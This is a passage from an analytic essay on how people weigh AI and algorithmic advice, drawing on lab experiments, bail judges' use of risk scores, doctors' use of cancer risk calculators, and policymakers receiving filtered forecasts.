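| People better: accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People better: correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI better: accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI better: correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Where people were better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven points. That would be a useful gain, but with 60 people per group its t value is only about 1.4, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

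The targeted bonus also made people slower, and they reported a higher mental load. They gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes (images completed multiplied by the share correct), compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. An office with a long queue of cases might therefore not want to offer the targeted bonus.

### Collecting the bonus with the AI's answer

The fixed bonus had a loophole. Participants who agreed with the AI earned 3p by accepting its answer, but could earn 6p by choosing to solve the image themselves and then picking the same category. Several participants wrote that they had done this.

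People chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 17.3% of the time without a bonus, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some of these answers came from honest work, since anyone who solves an image correctly will match the AI whenever it is also right. People who solve more images will therefore match the AI more often, even if they never copy it.

The images where the AI was better provide stronger evidence of copying. The AI had got these images right, while earlier annotators had mostly disagreed about them. Assuming everyone who accepted the AI's answer was correct, the people who chose to solve these images were right about 30% of the time without a bonus and 77% with the fixed bonus. The 3p bonus is very unlikely to have made people so much better at recognising distorted images. Most of them probably remembered the AI's answer, which they had just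 seen.

Acceptance fell on these images but accuracy rose slightly, so many people must have used the advice without clicking "accept". Holstein and colleagues describe the lower acceptance as underreliance, but it includes these people who used the advice.

The size of the fixed bonus probably made matters worse. Holstein and colleagues set it so that always solving would pay as much as always accepting the AI's answer, assuming that solving took 20 seconds per image. Participants with this bonus solved most of their images and still averaged only about 11 seconds per image. The bonus was too generous because solving took less time than assumed.

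An employer could prevent copying by hiding the AI's answer until the person has given their own, as in a judge-advisor experiment. This would take more time, because people would have to work on every case, including those where the AI is almost certainly right.

Kaur and colleagues discuss another possibility for experiments, paying more for correct answers when the AI is wrong. They warn that this would encourage the behaviour researchers want to measure. Such a bonus can also make people reject good advice. If a correct answer to a yes-or-no question pays 1 unit when the AI is right and 2 when it is wrong, someone who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right expects to earn 0.6 units by following it and 0.8 by overriding it.

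### Whether institutions should aim for less reliance

A lower rate of reliance is a poor target for an institution. In the image experiment, people without a bonus accepted the AI's answer 73% of the time where it was better and 22% where it was worse. The fixed bonus reduced reliance, but it also narrowed this gap from 51 points to 14, so people became less selective about when they clicked to accept the answer.

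In many cases people already rely on AI too little. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people did better than the AI (GPT-4o without web access) when it was unsure, but worse when it was confident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. In a second experiment, 74.9% of decisions were correct under this arrangement, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case and could see the AI's estimate.

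The argument against a blanket target gets stronger as AI improves. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on the same kind of statements and used their earlier results to predict how people would use its estimates. The AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. They predicted that people who saw its estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, and that the best division of work would reach 86.7%, with 13.9% of the statements left to people. A target that made people follow this system less often would probably lead to more errors.

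Even a target for reducing overreliance could mislead an institution. In Biswas's simulation, a good AI on hard tasks produced less than half as much overreliance as a poor one, measured by the errors people accepted unchecked. Yet people with the good AI fell short of the best choices open to them by more than twice as much. If real people behave like the simulated ones, an institution that began where it saw the most overreliance would start in the wrong place.

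An institution can also influence reliance without setting a target. The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. The Home Office says it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, according to a decision notice from the ICO, the data protection regulator. But the campaign group Privacy International found that officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

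In the model, writing that explanation adds to the effort of disagreeing. Suppose an official has already studied a case, has 6 units at stake, and needs 2 units of effort to write the explanation. Rejecting the recommendation is then worthwhile only if the official is at least 67% sure that it is wrong, compared with 50% if no explanation were required. The Home Office could remove this bias by asking for explanations in a random sample of cases, whichever way the official decided.

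## Professionals and officials whose decisions have real consequences

American courts have used algorithmic recommendations since at least the 2000s, and their records show how often officials depart from such advice when someone's freedom is at stake. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Release may depend on a payment, known as money bail. Many judges first see a risk score, which predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

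### How often court judges depart from the advice

Kentucky offers an unusually clear before-and-after comparison because its court judges had risk scores before they had recommendations. An officer described each case by phone and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The court judge decided within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Court judges could still decide otherwise if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

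Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 decisions from the months before the new law and the two years after it. Low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail 31% of the time before the law, which raised this by 15 percentage points, to 46%. Judges therefore still departed from the advice in roughly half of the cases it covered.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, but Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the risk level rather than the recommendation. For defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, Albright calculates that the recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

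The most telling cases are defendants with no risk factors who were charged with misdemeanours (minor offences). The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions for them by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though court judges could see without a score that they were low risk. Albright suggests that following a recommendation makes court judges less liable for a release that goes wrong. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure it directly.

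The number of people in jail changed much less. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the advice. Most of these defendants were already getting out, probably because many can pay money bail.

In Kentucky the advice was lenient, and court judges departed from it by being harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases and 62 court judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. These judges departed from the algorithm's advice in 18% of cases, about as often to be lenient as to be harsh. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges rejected 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

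They did not ignore it, however. Release rates fell by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

### Whether the departures help

It is hard to tell whether a court judge was right to detain someone, because a person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers could therefore use those judges' records to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

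The researchers then compared each court judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a court judge released 83 of 100 defendants, they compared that choice with releasing the 83 who had the lowest scores. The comparison therefore counted choosing the wrong people as an error, but not a preference for releasing more or fewer people.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, so that about 13 of every 83 released defendants had such an incident instead of about 11. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

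The last result is surprising enough to check. About 15.9% of the released defendants missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since 83% were released, these numbers imply that only about 9% of the people the court judges detained would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those they released.

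This calculation is sensitive to small errors, though. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9% by about six points. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. When Angelova and colleagues relied less on extrapolation, they still found that at least 87% of court judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted incidents by their cost to society, 91% did worse.

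The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They departed from it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores, so following it more closely doesn't explain their better results. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

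These court judges come closer to selective reliance than most people in the laboratory experiments. A court judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half quite well (a correlation of 0.64), so the better judges were not just lucky. But they would be hard to identify in advance, because years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict who would be good. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

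### A court judge who beat the algorithm

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) reports early data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first to test a widely used score called the Public Safety Assessment. Showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzes the authors' own trial of a pretrial risk score. The score's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

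The conflict with the mid-Atlantic results may be smaller than it looks. Only one judge took part in Dane County. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the trial may easily have found one of them, and its results are weak evidence about the other nine. The two studies also examined somewhat different decisions, one about cash bail and the other about whether the defendant was released at all.

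The design of the trial may also have weakened the effect of the score, which the court judge saw only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that someone who gets a score in half of all cases may disregard it to treat every defendant alike, but might use it more if it came with every case. They support this with a model and a simulation based on the Dane County data, which is a reason for caution about such trials but does not show what the judge was thinking.

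In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes from the wider literature that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One would expect this if most court judges depart from the advice whenever they feel strongly about a case.

### Bad news and elections

The mid-Atlantic records also show that after a judge heard the case of a defendant who was back in court for a homicide, rape or similar crime following an earlier release, release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts. They were back to normal by the fourth. Such a case reminds the judge of what can go wrong, but it gives almost no information about the next defendant, because these crimes are rare and the judge is usually not the one who released that person.

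The court judges who did worse than the algorithm accounted for this drop. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better court judges' rate hardly changed. The gap between the groups is only borderline significant, because each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points. Still, the gap fits the idea that better court judges are harder to distract.

Angelova and her colleagues examined the effect of longer-lasting pressure by studying an election in the same setting (*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 2024). Of 55 court judges, 17 were up for reelection in partisan contests in 2017. Just before the vote, these 17 became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detention. Shortly afterwards they went back to their usual practice. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind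 of scrutiny does not make people use algorithms more effectively.

The temporary change is good evidence that scrutiny matters, because the 38 court judges who faced no election provide a comparison. Angelova and colleagues report that the two groups handled very similar cases. In both, for example, 43% of defendants faced a felony charge and the algorithm recommended detention for 20%.

The evidence that scrutiny did no good is weaker. Suppose the release rate fell by 10 percentage points among defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, so that judges jailed two more people per 100 defendants overall. If 30% of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, such incidents would fall by 0.6 per 100 defendants. A change that small could easily go undetected in a study with 17 judges facing election, whether or not the extra detentions were well chosen.

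It is also unclear whether the court judges trusted the algorithm more or just wanted to look tough, since both would lead them to detain high-risk defendants. If a court judge releases someone who then commits a crime, an opponent may use the case in a campaign advertisement, but nobody can prove that a person in jail would have behaved well. An election should therefore push court judges towards detention even without an algorithm. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, likewise describes court judges who consider and use risk scores in light of bureaucratic, legal and political demands.

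### Doctors who change their estimate but not their decision

Bail decisions are yes-or-no choices, so they do not provide a weight of advice. The best professional evidence on that measure comes from British family doctors. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms such as those of bowel cancer. They estimated the risk of cancer, saw a real risk calculator's estimate, and could then revise theirs. On average they gave the two estimates equal weight, so the weight of advice was about 0.5. This is higher than in most laboratory experiments and similar to the weight contestants gave advice on the Norwegian game show.

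The algorithm rarely changed the doctors' decisions about whether to refer a patient to a specialist. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) examined another part of the data from the same project, covering 157 doctors. After seeing the algorithm's figure, the doctors changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time, but they switched between referring and not referring only 3% of the time.

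The two results are compatible because a decision changes only when the estimate crosses a threshold. British guidance sets the threshold for urgent referral at a risk of 3%. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20% and then sees the algorithm's estimate of 8% might settle on 14%, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but the patient is referred either way. The advice can change the decision only if the two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, or if the doctor uses a threshold other than 3%.

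If a ministry opens a new reception centre whenever it expects more than 90,000 refugees, it will open one whether the forecast is 100,000 or 160,000. So even if an official moves the forecast most of the way towards an advisor's (a high weight of advice), we learn little about how much the advisor influenced the decision.

Doctors also differ in their threshold for referral, which is related to how they judge the stakes. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 family doctors about nine hypothetical patients each. Afterwards, the doctors rated how bad it is to miss a cancer and how bad it is to refer someone needlessly. The worse they rated a missed cancer relative to a needless referral, the more likely they were to refer. A difference between the two ratings that was 50 points larger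 on a 100-point scale went with answers about 0.2 higher on a five-point referral scale.

Seeing the algorithm's estimate did not significantly weaken this link. The doctors left their referral answers unchanged 75% of the time, and the share of answers in favour of referral fell from 65% to 64%. Even with this information about the risk, the doctors' views on how serious a mistake would be still influenced their decisions. Kostopoulou and colleagues measured these views rather than varying them, and asked about them last, so some doctors may have adjusted their stated views to match their earlier answers.

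The evidence is mixed on whether fear of missing a cancer makes doctors accept a high risk estimate more readily than a low one. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* reports that the 157 doctors were reluctant to withhold a referral when the algorithm gave a low risk. But when the 200 doctors in the newer study changed their answers, they moved away from referral more often than towards it (268 times compared with 176).

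Other professionals give advice quite different weights. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's prognosis a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's a weight of 0.31. Pálfi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Logg and colleagues in which national security professionals gave algorithmic advice a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even on business forecasts and other questions outside their field.

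These weights cover much the same range as those of students and online workers, so professional status alone does not predict how far someone will move toward advice. The doctors were experts on a familiar task, but no patient's health depended on their answers.

### Civil servants and elected politicians

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran two experiments with Dutch citizens and a third with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. Neither group followed the algorithm more than the expert.

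In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants in the third experiment were not. They took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, a public failure can make officials more careful about one kind of error, which is more encouraging than how the court judges responded to violent crimes. But the researchers did not experimentally vary exposure to the scandal, so the civil servants may have differed from the citizens for other reasons.

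Research on elected politicians mostly concerns how they reason, not how they use AI. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other people. They were more likely than other people to stick with a course of action because of money already spent, and to prefer whichever option the researchers described as the status quo.

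Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled experiments run with both elites and the public. He concludes that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. He argues that many differences in their attitudes arise because elites have a different mix of backgrounds, and have little to do with expertise. If he is right, an experiment with ordinary people is a reasonable guide to how a minister in a similar situation would respond to advice.

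Experience is one reason leaders might still differ. A minister who has worked on migration for ten years may know which forecasts have failed before, much as some court judges seem to know which facts about a defendant matter. But experience may not help, since it made no detectable difference in the bail records. Court judges rarely find out which of their detentions were unnecessary, and ministers get even less feedback of this kind.

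Selection may matter more, because people who reach high office have usually won contests in which confidence helped, and confident people tend to give advice less weight. Voters and party leaders may also favour politicians who stick to their positions. The sunk-cost result is consistent with this, but it could equally come from how the job changes people. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test candidates before an election and compare narrow winners with narrow losers.

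### From paid tasks to political leaders

Even if leaders reason like everyone else, their situation differs from that of participants in a paid experiment. Kaur and colleagues warn that online workers in studies of AI advice may be motivated more by the money than by the imagined stakes. For example, a worker paid two dollars to play a court judge has only that payment at stake.

The differences matter in separate ways, so it helps to take them one at a time:

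| | Paid laboratory task | Political leader |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Usually a few dollars | Lives, public money, a career |
| Who bears the loss | The participant | Mostly other people |
| Outcome | Often known within minutes | Known after years, if ever |
| Audience | None, or a researcher | Voters, party, press, parliament |
| Earlier position | A private first estimate | Often a public promise |
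| Route of the advice | Straight from the advisor | Through several layers of staff |

The size of the stake may matter less than expected. In Nairobi, a bonus worth a month's income made students spend much longer on questions but hardly improved their answers. A leader with a great deal at stake will probably ask for more advice and spend more time on it, but there is no good evidence that the leader would give it more weight or judge it better.

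The kind of stake may matter more. In most laboratory tasks, an estimate that is 20 too high is penalized the same as one that is 20 too low. Leaders often fear one of these errors more than the other. Like the doctors, they may then change how sure they need to be before acting, without changing their view of the facts. An observer who sees only the decision may mistake this caution for trust in the advice.

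Leaders also seldom suffer the full consequences of their mistakes. Under the rule from *When Thinking Pays Off*, they should therefore rely on advice more than the public interest requires, unless concern for their reputation makes up for the consequences they escape. Bail judges decide whether other people go to jail, but this is true of all of them, so court records can't be used to compare them with judges who bear the consequences themselves. To test the prediction, an experiment would have to give the same judges the same advice and vary whether they or strangers lost money when the judges were wrong.

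Delayed feedback makes it harder to learn whom to trust. In the experiment with puzzles and a chatbot, people who learned the right answer after each puzzle, and could earn a bonus, followed more good advice and less bad advice. A minister who adopts a ten-year migration forecast gets no such prompt feedback, and never sees what would have happened under the other plan. This should make leaders depend on an advisor's reputation and on visible failures. The bail records support the point about visible failures, since one violent crime by an unrelated defendant changed bail decisions for several shifts. It is unknown how quickly such a reaction would fade in a minister, who makes far fewer decisions.

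An audience with known views can make a leader more or less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. Court judges followed the algorithm more before an election, when it recommended what they presumably thought voters wanted. The freelance workers in Almog's experiment followed an AI system less when they expected an evaluator to disapprove. A leader may likewise reject a good forecast because it came from a machine if voters distrust AI, but may find it hard to refuse after promising to modernise the government. This difference has the best evidence behind it, and it predicts that accuracy will have little to do with whether the leader follows the advice.

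Officials who have made a public promise will probably give less weight to advice that contradicts it and more weight to advice that supports it. Tetlock's work on commitment and audiences suggests this, although it did not involve an advisor. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. The politicians tended to misread it when it conflicted with what they already believed. Giving them more evidence made their prior attitudes more influential, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Giving a stubborn minister a second and a third forecast may therefore make the minister rely even more on existing beliefs. The experiment did not, however, measure how far the politicians would have changed a numerical estimate.

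### When staff pass on the advice

The last difference, which laboratory experiments almost never include, is that advice often passes through several people before it reaches the decision-maker. A minister rarely sees what an AI system produced. An analyst interprets it, someone else summarises it, and an adviser turns the summary into a single page. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls one result "qualification attrition", meaning that assumptions and doubts get weaker or disappear along the way, even if everybody does their own part competently. This is a theory, and Hill doesn't measure how often it happens, but we can still work out how it would affect a decision.

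Suppose the minister's own forecasts of refugee numbers have errors with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the AI system's have one of 40,000 because a new war has made its data unreliable. If the errors are independent, the forecast deserves a weight of 0.2. The analyst knows about the problem and writes a warning. The warning doesn't fit on the final page, so the minister assumes that the system is as good as usual, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and gives the forecast a weight of 0.8. These are the consequences:

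| What the minister does | Weight of advice | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | 0 | 20,000 |
| Reads the warning | 0.2 | about 17,900 |
| Never sees the warning | 0.8 | about 32,200 |

In this case, the minister weighs the advice sensibly given the information on the page, but still does much worse than if they had ignored the advice. Higher stakes would help only if they led the minister to ask what information was missing.

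Staff can also soften a forecast that they expect the minister to dislike. Suppose the minister expects 100,000 people, the AI system forecasts 160,000, and the staff report "around 130,000". The minister gives the reported figure a weight of 0.5 and settles on 115,000. This is an open-minded response to the staff's figure, but it gives the system's forecast a weight of only 0.25 (15,000 ÷ 60,000). Because the softened figure is closer to the minister's own, it may also make the minister more confident in their original estimate.

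If higher stakes make staff more anxious to please, this second kind of filtering should get worse when the forecast matters most. Researchers could test this by giving a forecast to real policy teams instead of individuals, randomly telling some teams what their minister expects, and comparing the figure each team passes to its minister with the one it received. An experiment that gives the original forecast directly to a minister can't detect this filtering because it bypasses the staff.
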